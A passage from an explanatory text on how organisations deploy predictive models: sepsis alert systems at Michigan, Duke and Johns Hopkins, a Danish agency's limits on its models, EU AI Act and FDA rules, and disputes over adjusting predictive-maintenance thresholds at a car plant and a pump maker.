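| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model found 843 of the 2,552 cases, or 33%. It also raised false alarms in 6,128 stays, so a nurse who responded to an alert had roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding a patient with sepsis.

This was partly because the model was weak. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported a much better figure.

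The other reason is that most patients do not have sepsis. The model raised false alarms in 17% of stays without sepsis. Even if it had found every case, that rate would have produced 2.4 false alarms per case. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same model would find about 7 of the 20 cases in every 1,000 stays and raise about 167 false alarms, or 25 for each case found. Moving the software to a ward where sepsis is rarer can therefore make its alerts much less useful, even if nobody changes the code.

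Some of the 843 patients would have gained little from the alert, because their doctors were already treating them. The researchers found that the model identified only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

### What Epic changed

One fault in the first model was using antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's judgement. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of this problem.

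Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. Version 2 had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It also outperformed the original when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

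The 2021 Michigan result is therefore out of date for Epic's current model, but it is still relevant to hospitals that use the original. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Version 2's performance still depends heavily on where it runs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. With each site using its own threshold, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, but Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

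The model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.86 for version 2 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The lower figure is probably closer to a nurse's experience, since she has to respond to the score in front of her.

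Version 2 is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless the result of a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result, compared with about 10% at Emory. Epic can tell hospitals about this limitation, but only the people who draw and process the blood can address it.

### The telephone calls at Duke

Duke had already tried an automatic warning for patients who were getting worse. For some patients it appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 a team there began work on a new tool, Sepsis Watch, and designed the staff's work and the model together. Sendak and colleagues, who were on the team, call the result a socio-technical system.

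Sepsis Watch went into use in November 2018. Every hour, a neural network estimates each emergency patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Patients above 60% appear in red on a tablet, and about one in five of them turn out to have sepsis. Patients who already meet the criteria appear in black. The tablet belongs to a rapid response nurse, who has critical care experience and covers the whole hospital. She telephones the emergency doctor about each patient in red or black, and only the doctor can decide to treat.

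The design specified who should call whom, about which patients, and who had the final word, but not how to persuade a busy doctor to listen. Elish and Watkins studied what happened next. In *Repairing Innovation*, they argue that a new AI tool breaks existing working relationships, and that people have to mend these before the tool can work as intended. They call this "repair work", and at Duke the nurses did most of it.

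The nurses' calls to doctors reversed the usual chain of command, and many of the nurses and doctors had never met because they worked in different parts of the hospital. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes a nurse's reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" Royer (2020) notes in a summary of the study that the nurse had not seen the patient. Some emergency doctors did not consider sepsis a priority and found the calls a nuisance. When they asked why the software had flagged a patient, the nurse could not tell them, because the team had built no explanations into it.

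The nurses therefore began reading the patient's chart before calling a doctor, a step the designers had not planned. "We would gather more information to arm ourselves for that phone call," Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, said in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. They learned the doctors' schedules and avoided calling at bad times. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also gauged the doctors' mood by asking how they were. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues.

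Some of this tact may have caused delays. The nurses were supposed to call at once about a high-risk patient, but Hao writes that they decided to make one call a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy. The model predicts sepsis only four hours ahead. If the nurses kept strictly to one call, a patient flagged an hour after it could have developed sepsis long before the next. They may have called sooner about the patients in black, and an early call does no good if the doctor ignores it. Still, the hospital needed to know how long the nurses waited to pass on alerts, for the same reason that it needs to know when nurses work around a bar-code scanner.

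Staff also came up with wrong explanations when none were provided. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched the record for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses.

Other improvements went into the official procedure. At first the rapid response nurse asked a charge nurse, who managed arrivals, to make sure that patients got their treatment, and the charge nurse had to pass the message on. Sendak (2020) reports in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the team soon had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly, as Cherns's principle of information recommends. The nurses had also been using a paper form alongside the tablet. An update in January 2019 added some of the form's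 functions to the software, with longer comments and a marker for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given.

Duke estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations tend to overlook repair work and undervalue the people who do it. One remedy is to assign the work to dedicated staff. WellSpan, an American health system described by the patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, has a round-the-clock team of remote nurses who assess sepsis alerts and contact the patient's doctor or nurse. Each WellSpan hospital helped decide how its own staff would receive these messages.

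Hospital managers at Duke thought care had improved dramatically. Elish and Watkins wondered whether this was because of the model or simply because the calls kept sepsis in the doctors' minds. The planned evaluation compared results before and after the launch, so it could not separate the two explanations. A hospital could separate them by having nurses make the same number of calls about patients picked by a much simpler rule.

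### Prompt responses and survival at Johns Hopkins

The most encouraging figures come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Unlike Sepsis Watch, it lists reasons for each alert. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals over two years and caught more than 80% of sepsis cases. Scientific American credited it with getting patients treated nearly two hours sooner and cutting sepsis deaths by 18%.

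The figure for deaths comes from a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper by Adams and colleagues, who studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients, the death rate was about 18% lower among those whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it shows only that patients did better when staff responded quickly, not how many would have died without TREWS. The difference could have several causes. Staff may respond fastest to textbook cases, which are also easier to treat. They may be slower when a patient has several other serious illnesses that hide the sepsis and also make death more likely. A well-staffed ward will probably answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. Staff may instead hurry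 to the patients who look worst, which would make a quick response seem less helpful than it is. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded information, such as blood pressure, so it would miss a doctor's first impression of the patient.

Even if quick treatment did save these patients, some of their doctors may have been about to give it anyway. To find out what an alert adds, researchers need to randomly choose which patients' staff receive one. One hospital did this with Epic's model before version 2 came out. *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, the hospital's own account in AJMC, describes a trial with about 600 patients in which pharmacists also received the warnings. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner. This suggests that a hospital can get some benefit from a weak model if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. The trial does not show that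 the model was good, because it tested the alerts and the pharmacists' involvement together.

### How the mismatches arise

Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) argue in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* that researchers' two common explanations for problems like Duke's leave out the users: designers do not understand the work, or the technology is too limited. They spent more than 100 hours observing an English organisation that was introducing a model to help prevent falls among older people. They then reviewed 22 long-term studies of similar tools and held workshops with 15 practitioners.

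Their list has 11 kinds of mismatch between a tool and the work around it, arranged by when they appear:

- **Gathering data:** inconsistent data, poor physical conditions and restricted access to data.
- **Interpreting the output:** clues that the model lacks, a prediction that does not match the user's goal, and output that never reaches the person deciding.
- **Taking action:** users who want to know causes when the model only predicts, and conflicts over values.
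- **At any stage:** disrupted communication, poor understanding of the tool and extra work.

Reinmund and colleagues describe three sources of these mismatches. Some result from design decisions, especially when the people with authority are far from the patients. For example, managers might choose to predict long-term costs when front-line staff need to know who is in danger today. Others come from technical limits. In the falls project, people tried to choose services for clients based on the factors that mattered most in the model's predictions, but services could not change many of those factors. The rest arise when users don't use the model as its designers intended, such as when they notice that it has missed something visible in the patient and rely on it less.

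The sepsis cases show that a single problem can have more than one of these origins. Sepsis Watch gave no reasons for its alerts partly because neural networks are hard to explain, which is a technical limit. Duke's clinical leaders had also made a design choice to put accuracy ahead of explanations. Users then made up their own explanations. A hospital that recognised only the technical limit might wait for better software, when better training would have helped straight away.

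The framework also makes departures from the script look more harmful than they were at Duke, where one such departure, reading the chart before a call, made the tool usable. Reinmund and colleagues call their account of the three processes provisional and do not estimate how common each one is. The framework is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a tool that is working poorly than as a way to predict which tools will fail.

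### Stating in advance what may change

If a sepsis model needs retraining for each hospital and again as patients and treatments change, a regulator has to decide whether its approval covers the retrained versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including some software, and a significant change to a device normally requires another review. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again.

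The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In each plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes can be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals.

The maker of a sepsis model might propose to retrain it every year on each hospital's records. The plan could require each new version to find at least 80% of cases in data it has not seen, with no more false alarms than the old version, and keep the old version in use if the new one fails. The maker would still need a new application to start selling the model for newborn babies.

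This is a specification of how another specification may change, and it is incomplete for some of the same reasons. The maker can list only the changes it foresees, and it must also account for the effects of the model's own alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could stop flagging similar patients, much as the policing program described earlier sent patrols away from the places they had made safer. In 2020 Sendak described this as an open research problem for Sepsis Watch. If a plan calls for annual retraining but includes no method for handling this problem, the model could get worse each year even though the maker follows the approved procedure.

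A change control plan also applies only to products that the FDA regulates as devices. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, not as a diagnostic device. The team relied instead on a committee of nurses, doctors and managers, which met monthly during the pilot to hear complaints and approve changes. The committee could change both the software and whom the nurse telephoned.

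## A Danish agency that limits where its models may act

At Duke, nurses and doctors adapted their work to a model whose reasoning nobody could explain to them. An organisation can instead restrict where a model acts so that its unpredictable behaviour does little harm, an approach researchers call envelopment.

The word "envelope" comes from industrial robotics, where it means the space a robot arm can reach. Factories often mark this space with stripes on the floor. As long as people stay outside the stripes, the robot does not need to recognise them, and its makers do not need to specify what it should do if a person comes within reach.

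In Ashby's terms, the factory makes up for the robot's few responses by reducing the number of disturbances it faces. In the earlier example, 16 responses were too few to give the same result for 64 disturbances, but they could be enough if barriers kept out 48. Somebody still has to keep those 48 out or deal with them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the idea of envelopment to AI, and Scott Robbins later listed five things an organisation can limit: a system's boundaries, training data, inputs, outputs and functions. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) used that list to interpret what a Danish government agency had already done without knowing the theory.

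### Eight projects at a business register

The Danish Business Authority has about 700 employees. It keeps a register of about 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. The agency set up a machine-learning lab in 2017 as the number of documents grew. The lab's data scientists build prototypes with case workers, who know the subject and propose most of the projects. A steering committee decides which models to use, and outside consultants install and maintain them.

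The agency must be able to justify its decisions, including in court if it dissolves a company. Staff can explain a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fairly easily. A neural network may be more accurate, but nobody can usefully explain why it produced a particular answer. The agency wanted to use more accurate models where it could do so safely.

Asatiani and colleagues held 21 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and October 2020. One researcher, a doctoral student whose post the agency half funded, had kept field diaries there since 2017. The team also read project documents and checked the code to see which model each project used. The first two columns of the table below come from their descriptions, and the third is an inference from the tasks.

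| Project | What the model produces | How a person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Probability that someone has signed a company's founding document | Look at the page |
| ID Verification | Text from an identity document | Compare it with the picture |
| Sector Code | Probable industry codes for a company | Read what the company says it does |
| Land and Buildings | Probability that a company's accounting for property breaks the rules | Read its accounting policies |
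| Auditor's Statement | Probability of violations in how a company values its assets | Examine the valuations |
| Company Registration | Probability that a new company is fraudulent | Investigate the company |
| Bankruptcy | Probability that a company will fail | Wait |
| Recommendation | Suggested pages for users of the agency's website | See whether people use them |

### One founding document

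When someone starting a company uploads a photo of its founding document, a filter first checks that the photo shows a paper document. The lab added this filter after an outside evaluator gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The lab had trained the model only on black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable.

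If the picture passes the filter, a neural network estimates three probabilities: that the document has a handwritten signature, that it has a digital one, and that it has none. A case worker who finds no signature rejects the document, and the carpenter does not get a business number. If he rings to ask why, she can say that she looked and it was not signed, instead of having to tell him, as one data scientist put it, that "the neural network said it because of a variable 644 in the corner".

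Asatiani and colleagues write that a case worker always verifies a decision suggested by a model, but a case worker's account is less clear. The model marks each document as signed or not signed, and staff then "go through" the cases, which could mean all of them or only those marked unsigned. If staff open only the unsigned ones, they will correct any wrongful rejections but miss any unsigned document that the model marked as signed.

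### The agency's limits

Besides the filter, the agency set boundaries by building small models with one narrow job each. It connected them loosely, so one model's mistake would be less likely to spread to the others. A team leader at the lab called this "feeding the dragon, organization-wise, with one little biscuit at a time". Some limits were stricter than others. Of the roughly 160 rules for annual reports, some stop a company from filing until it corrects an error. With others, the company gets a warning that most people do it differently but can carry on.

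To control training data, the agency ruled out models that keep learning from new cases on their own. A model changes only when staff retrain it, so they can look at the data first. Most of the models output a probability, and a person makes the decision.

The researchers' example of an input limit is a less convincing case of envelopment. People photographed their identity documents in bad light and at odd angles, and the ready-made software that read them returned very poor results. The lab improved the results by rotating the pictures, which made the ones people sent easier for the software to process. An envelope would have kept the bad pictures out.

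A limit on functions means refusing to use a model for some purpose even though it would do the job accurately. Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of such limits at the agency, and suggest that the law had already defined each system's purpose narrowly. But the lab's chief data scientist told them that one model needed extra governance to make sure staff did not go beyond their original intentions, partly because it used people's incomes, which are secret in Denmark. This extra governance sounds rather like a limit on functions. Robbins's categories also overlap, since the document filter could equally count as an input limit.

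### The people who move the limits

Asatiani and colleagues call the envelopment socio-technical because staff set the limits, watch how they work and change them. None of the people they interviewed described a purely technical way of restricting a model. For some models, the lab suggests a threshold and case workers can raise or lower it. Case workers can also "mute" a model, as they did when they found one model's output useless. The lab then took that model down and retrained it.

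Retraining regularly brings data scientists and case workers together, and they do not all want the same thing. One case worker's team wanted a model that would point to suspicious patterns nobody had thought of, while other departments wanted more cases like the ones they had already found. The case worker objected that many bakeries had committed fraud years earlier, but the same businesses now claimed to sell flowers or make computers. A model trained to look for bakeries would have missed those businesses.

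Minimal critical specification also fixes the boundaries and leaves the inside open, but Herbst left the inside to the work group because its members could see what the work needed. The agency leaves the inside of a neural network alone because nobody can specify it, and keeps the boundary tight for the same reason. The composite miners handled disturbances by having more ways to respond, whereas the agency reduces the number of disturbances that reach its signature model. The miners could also recognize when a rule no longer suited the coal face, while the model had no way to detect that a toy was outside its competence.

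The two approaches can work together. The agency's case workers handle whatever it keeps away from a model, and they have a good deal of freedom in how they use the model's answers. The tight limits on the software would be much less useful if the staff were equally restricted.

### What the limits cost

The safest arrangement, in which staff check every document, may save very little time. If looking for a signature takes ten seconds, checking 1,000 documents takes nearly three hours, with or without a model. If the model marks 100 as unsigned and staff open only those, they finish in about 17 minutes but miss any unsigned documents among the other 900. Asatiani and colleagues report neither error rates nor time saved, so their study does not show how the agency balanced the two.

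Human checking also protects less when the answer is hard to check. A case worker who investigates the companies flagged by the fraud model learns about its false alarms but not about the frauds it missed. Outside consultants, not agency staff, use the bankruptcy model, and the agency takes no responsibility for what they do with it. Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an explainable model before setting limits on one that nobody can explain, because an equally accurate alternative often exists.

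An envelope can become outdated as the world changes. The ban on continuous learning keeps bad data out, but it also leaves a model unable to adapt until staff retrain it. Staff will probably notice if the model starts producing nonsense, but they are less likely to notice if it fails to flag a new kind of fraud, because nothing appears on their screens.

The researchers could not follow the long-term effects. They interviewed everyone in the lab but only two of the agency's case workers, both of whom worked closely with the lab. The study is good evidence that an organisation can set and revise such limits, but much weaker evidence that ordinary case workers catch the models' mistakes.

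### Models with more than one job

Limits on inputs and training data are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because it accepts almost any text and the organisation using it usually had no say in its training. The organisation can still limit what the model's output can do. For example, it can let an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) read the company register but not change it, or draft a letter but not send it. Ordinary access permissions can enforce these limits however the model behaves.

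Useful agents combine tools, which makes their possible actions hard to review. An agent with five tools can use them in 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 different sequences of up to four steps. With ten tools there are 11,110, not counting differences in what the agent writes at each step. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, such as reading confidential files and sending email. Nobody can review every combination, so the organisation has to limit the consequences, for example by capping payments or requiring approval for irreversible actions. Each of these limits also makes the agent less useful. The Danish study does not show how well they would work, because every model in it had a single task.

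### Purpose beforehand, supervision afterwards

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with the same problem partly before a system goes into use and partly afterwards. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service, from the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds models for its own use can be both.

The provider states an intended purpose in advance. The European Commission's online text of Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The idea comes from product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters notes in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. The Danish filter blocks a picture of a toy, but a written limit on use works only if people read it and comply.

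For high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, the act therefore adds duties that continue during use. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Recital 155 gives one reason, which is that some systems continue to learn during use. The Danish agency avoided this risk by refusing to use such systems. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

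Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and make sure any input data they control is suitable. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources for oversight, which is close to minimal critical specification.

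Under the act, retraining a model is not a "substantial modification" if the provider planned the change in its original assessment. This resembles the American change control plans for medical devices.

Small models may also be exempt from most of these duties. Under Article 6, a system in one of the act's listed high-risk areas can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk. Recital 53, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, lists sorting incoming documents into categories as an example, so the signature model would probably qualify. Developers cannot get the same treatment just by dividing an agent into small steps. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines exempt only parts that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

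A declared purpose only weakly limits how people use a general-purpose system. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Under an amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original developer must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access. The developer is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one, so the employer could have legal duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

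For one kind of harm, the same regulation is not limited to a system's declared purpose. From 2 December 2026, it bans the supply of systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended to produce such images if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

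### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The dates for human oversight and deployer duties are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
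- **2 August 2030**, at the latest, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the rules began to apply.

The postponement does not mention the article on monitoring by providers, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are also postponed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (Angene 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*).

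Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company with an old hiring tool therefore has a legal reason to keep the design as it is, even if its recruiters have found good reasons to change it.

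## Predictive maintenance: factory staff who keep correcting the system

The Danish agency filters out unsuitable pictures before they reach its signature model. A factory can't protect software that predicts breakdowns in quite the same way, because the sensors have to report whatever a machine does, including things nobody expected. The software can therefore raise many false alarms, and somebody has to keep correcting it. Herrmann describes how two manufacturers approached this problem, and how people at one of them disagreed over who should make the corrections.

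### How software predicts a breakdown

A factory can repair a machine after it breaks, service it on a fixed schedule, or monitor its condition and act when it shows signs of trouble. The third approach, predictive maintenance, should prevent more sudden stoppages than waiting for a breakdown, and it wastes fewer parts than replacing them on a schedule while they still work.

The simplest way to predict a fault is to set a threshold. *Intervening Interaction* (Herrmann and Nierhoff, 2018), a set of slides about a car plant, gives the example of a robot's coolant tube, which may have a kink if its pressure rises by more than 50%. A maintenance worker can suggest such a rule from experience, and anyone can understand it. But, in the slides' words, "Every robot is its own robot", so one threshold may not suit a whole factory.

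*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) points out that people must adjust each threshold by hand to suit the signal, and that a single threshold can also miss anomalies when readings are normally low. Suppose a pump vibrates at 2 millimetres per second by day and 0.5 at night, when it runs slowly, and the alarm is set at 2.5. If a bearing starts to fail at night, the vibration could quadruple without triggering the alarm.

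Many systems therefore add anomaly detection software, which learns what normal readings look like and flags any that differ. It does not need examples of breakdowns, which are scarce in a well-run factory, and it can detect problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. But an unusual reading may have a harmless cause, such as a new cleaning fluid. Because faults are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, as they did with the sepsis models.

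Feedback from a real fault can help considerably. In *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate* (2026), researchers at the University of Genoa took software that detects faults from the sound of a machine and adapted it using recordings of the first fault. Its score rose from 23 to 64 out of 100 on a measure that reflects both how many alarms are real and how many faults the software finds. However, a factory has to wait for a fault, and somebody has to identify which recordings belong to it.

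### One warning at a car plant

Herrmann's first case is a division of a German car manufacturer that makes chassis and employs about 1,500 people. Herrmann studied the company's documents, interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner, and identified 77 challenges in introducing predictive maintenance. Four interviews can reveal many kinds of problem, but they are too few to estimate how often each one occurs.

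Herrmann and Nierhoff's slides appear to describe the same project. Before it began, the plant had no maintenance schedule. When a part broke, production stopped, and the operator had to replace it as fast as possible.

Staff wrote the first warning rules from their own experience, and the project team later considered using machine learning to find the rules instead. During testing, the software produced many false alarms. An operator had to inspect the equipment each time, so operators collected the warnings and dealt with the most urgent first. This made the work manageable, but a real warning could wait behind several false ones.

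Suppose the pressure in robot 14's coolant tube rises by 55%. Under the workflow designed for the plant, the warning goes to the plant operator, who inspects the tube. If the tube is kinked, she decides whether to have it repaired immediately, during a break or at the weekend. She can also leave the decision to a coordination meeting, where the participants may call in specialists. If the part is expensive, the participants might decide to replace it during repairs already planned for Saturday and have the new part delivered to the machine beforehand. The operator records what she found and did, to help colleagues who get similar warnings and to provide data for improving the software.

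Suppose instead that the tube has no kink. The coolant is thick on cold mornings, so the pressure always jumps for the first 15 minutes. The operator has nothing more to do to the tube, but she still has to consider the rule. Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest asking whether the problem was real, whether the warning came at a suitable time, and whether the assumed cause and the estimate of how long the repair could wait were correct. They describe this as a shift from maintaining the plant to maintaining hypotheses about it.

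The operator might try raising robot 14's limit to 60%. Under Herrmann and Nierhoff's proposal, the software then checks whether it would still have issued the past warnings that proved correct. If an earlier kink raised the pressure by only 57%, the new limit would have missed it. She could try 56% instead, or keep the old limit and ignore the first 15 minutes after a cold start. The plant had not decided who could make such a change permanent.

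The check is limited by the plant's records. If robot 14's tube has kinked only twice, and both kinks doubled the pressure, almost any new limit will pass the check. The slides raise a similar doubt about letting machine learning adjust the thresholds, since there may be too few comparable cases to learn from.

Some of the people Herrmann interviewed expected that much less of this work would be needed. They assumed nearly all warnings would be correct, so the software could schedule the repair, assign staff and order parts while a supervisor approved each step. Plant operators doubted a supervisor in charge of a whole series of robots would know enough about their daily maintenance. Herrmann adds that the job could be monotonous and that the supervisor might start approving everything out of habit.

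The choice depends heavily on the number of false alarms. If the plant gets 100 warnings a month and each inspection takes half an hour, inspecting them all takes 50 hours. With five false alarms, only two and a half of those hours are wasted, and a more automatic system looks attractive. With 80, the automatic system would order parts for many healthy machines. Herrmann does not give the plant's actual rate.

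### How a pump maker turns anomalies into rules

The second company makes pumps and installs them at its customers' sites. Customers can use the company's monitoring software themselves, but many leave this to its customer service team. The software displays live readings and graphs, issues warnings when a reading crosses a threshold, and uses a learned detector to find problems that the thresholds miss. The team includes technicians, such as electricians, and data analysts, who also work with the software's developers, including in weekly meetings.

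When the detector flags an anomaly, the analysts work out which combination of readings caused it. The technicians judge whether it is a serious problem or something normal but rare, sometimes with help from the engineers who develop the pumps. If they understand the cause, they take steps to protect the customer's pump and add a rule to the conventional warning software.

For example, the detector might flag a pump that is drawing more current but moving less water. A technician opens the pump and finds rags caught in the impeller, the rotating part that moves the water. The team adds a rule that triggers a warning when current rises by 10% and flow falls by 10%. The next time this happens, the screen can show which rule triggered the warning, so the technician knows where to look without asking an analyst.

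The nurses at Duke could not tell doctors why the software had flagged a patient. The pump maker has the same difficulty with its detector, but it employs analysts to work out the reasons and puts them in the same team as the technicians. The analysts learn more about pumps, and the technicians get better at interpreting data. Staff can also explain problems in terms customers understand.

Herrmann concedes that some people might consider turning anomalies into rules unproductive extra work. He defends it by saying that it gives staff a feeling of control, and he calls it a form of appropriation. This defence is rather weak if the customer mainly wants a working pump. A better one is that the team has to work out each kind of fault only once. But the rule will often be cruder than the pattern the detector found, so the company needs to keep the detector running too. Somebody also has to remove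 old rules, or the list will grow more complicated, as Lehman expected of any program in use.

What the team learns spreads less easily to the rest of the company, which relies on a formal reporting system. Herrmann would like it to flow more freely to the people who design and manufacture the pumps. If they could make an impeller that did not catch rags, the rule would be unnecessary.

The pump maker was already using its detector when Herrmann studied it, so this case is better evidence of what people do in practice than the car plant, where much was still being planned. But Herrmann does not report how many anomalies the team investigated, how many became rules or how many breakdowns the rules prevented.

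### Who may change a threshold

Middle managers at the car plant expected many warnings to be inaccurate or not worth acting on, so they accepted that the software might need continual adjustment. They proposed that only a few authorised "key users" should make the adjustments and decide who would do each maintenance job and when. They feared that other staff would manipulate the thresholds to give themselves less work. For instance, an operator who raised the coolant limit from 50% to 90% would have fewer tubes to inspect. Central control would also let managers track every change.

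Plant operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to know each machine's quirks. Interviewees also worried that key users would be overworked and might decide out of mistrust instead of expertise. The alternative was to let the people who run and repair the machines try out changes immediately. A team of experienced operators, their foremen and specialist workshops would then discuss each change, compare it with past cases and decide whether to keep it.

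Herrmann does not report that any operator manipulated a threshold, but the managers' fear was reasonable. An operator who avoids an inspection saves time today, while the breakdown may happen on someone else's shift. The fillers in Durham who left coal for the next shift had much the same incentive. The incentive is weaker if the operator will have to deal with the breakdown herself, so managers could reduce it by changing how they assign the work. An operator may also silence a warning in good faith but by mistake if it is useful only once every two years, as a nurse might decide that scanning is a waste of time.

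The operators' objection is also reasonable, especially in a large plant. Suppose there are 300 robots with ten thresholds each, and 2% of the thresholds need attention in a given week. The key users would have 60 cases to handle, and in most of them they would have to ask the operator what was going on.

Herrmann favours the operators' approach because it uses more people's knowledge and lets them influence the software they work with. He sees a risk that staff will make informal decisions that nobody else can follow, and that managers will feel they have lost control. He thinks the main risks with key users are that the company will miss possible improvements and that other staff will have less chance to develop their skills.

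Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest a compromise they call an intervention, a change of limited duration and scope that people can cancel at any time. The operator could set robot 14's limit to 56% for two weeks, after which the old limit would return unless the team had approved the new one. Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, warns that an intervention can be risky if other people do not know whether it is still active. The plant could deal with this by displaying each trial change with the operator's name and an end date.

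That would address much of the managers' worry by making changes hard to hide, but a trial limit could still suppress a real warning and the line could stop. Herrmann reports no test of either arrangement, so nobody knows which would have led to fewer breakdowns. A company with two similar production lines could use one arrangement on each for a year and compare the breakdowns and the hours spent on inspections.

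The dispute would matter less if the adjustments soon ended. Herrmann and Nierhoff describe two possible futures. In one, a few experts, or machine learning, get the thresholds right during a short introductory phase. In the other, sensors and other technology keep changing, and the plant always needs many experienced people to adjust the rules. Cherns's principle of incompletion supports the second prediction. If the adjustments do stop, managers should be wary of concluding that the thresholds are right, because Tyre and Orlikowski found that people often stop adapting a technology while it still has unsolved problems.

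### Keeping the organisation in the loop

People who write about human-centred AI often recommend keeping a "human in the loop", someone who can check the software's output and overrule it. Drawing on the car plant study, Herrmann and his colleague Pfeiffer argue that this person also needs support from the organisation. Their term "keeping the organisation in the loop" covers the management, teamwork and learning that make oversight possible.

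Suppose the operator has overridden robot 14's coolant alarm three times this month. Management must already have told her under what conditions she may do this and given her enough time to check the tube. Her team leader and the human resources department need to have prepared her for the software's mistakes. She also needs to know that her colleagues and supervisors will appreciate her challenging a warning. If they treat every override as a nuisance, she will probably stop making them.

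Other people have to know about the override too. A service team that sees an unanswered alarm must know why the employee dismissed it. Somebody has to review whether her decisions were reasonable and notice if she keeps making the same one, which suggests that the rule needs changing. Management must also watch for changes elsewhere that affect the software, such as a new law or contract that rules out some kinds of override. Herrmann also suggests that employees decide what they would do before looking at the software's proposal, since this makes them more likely to question it.

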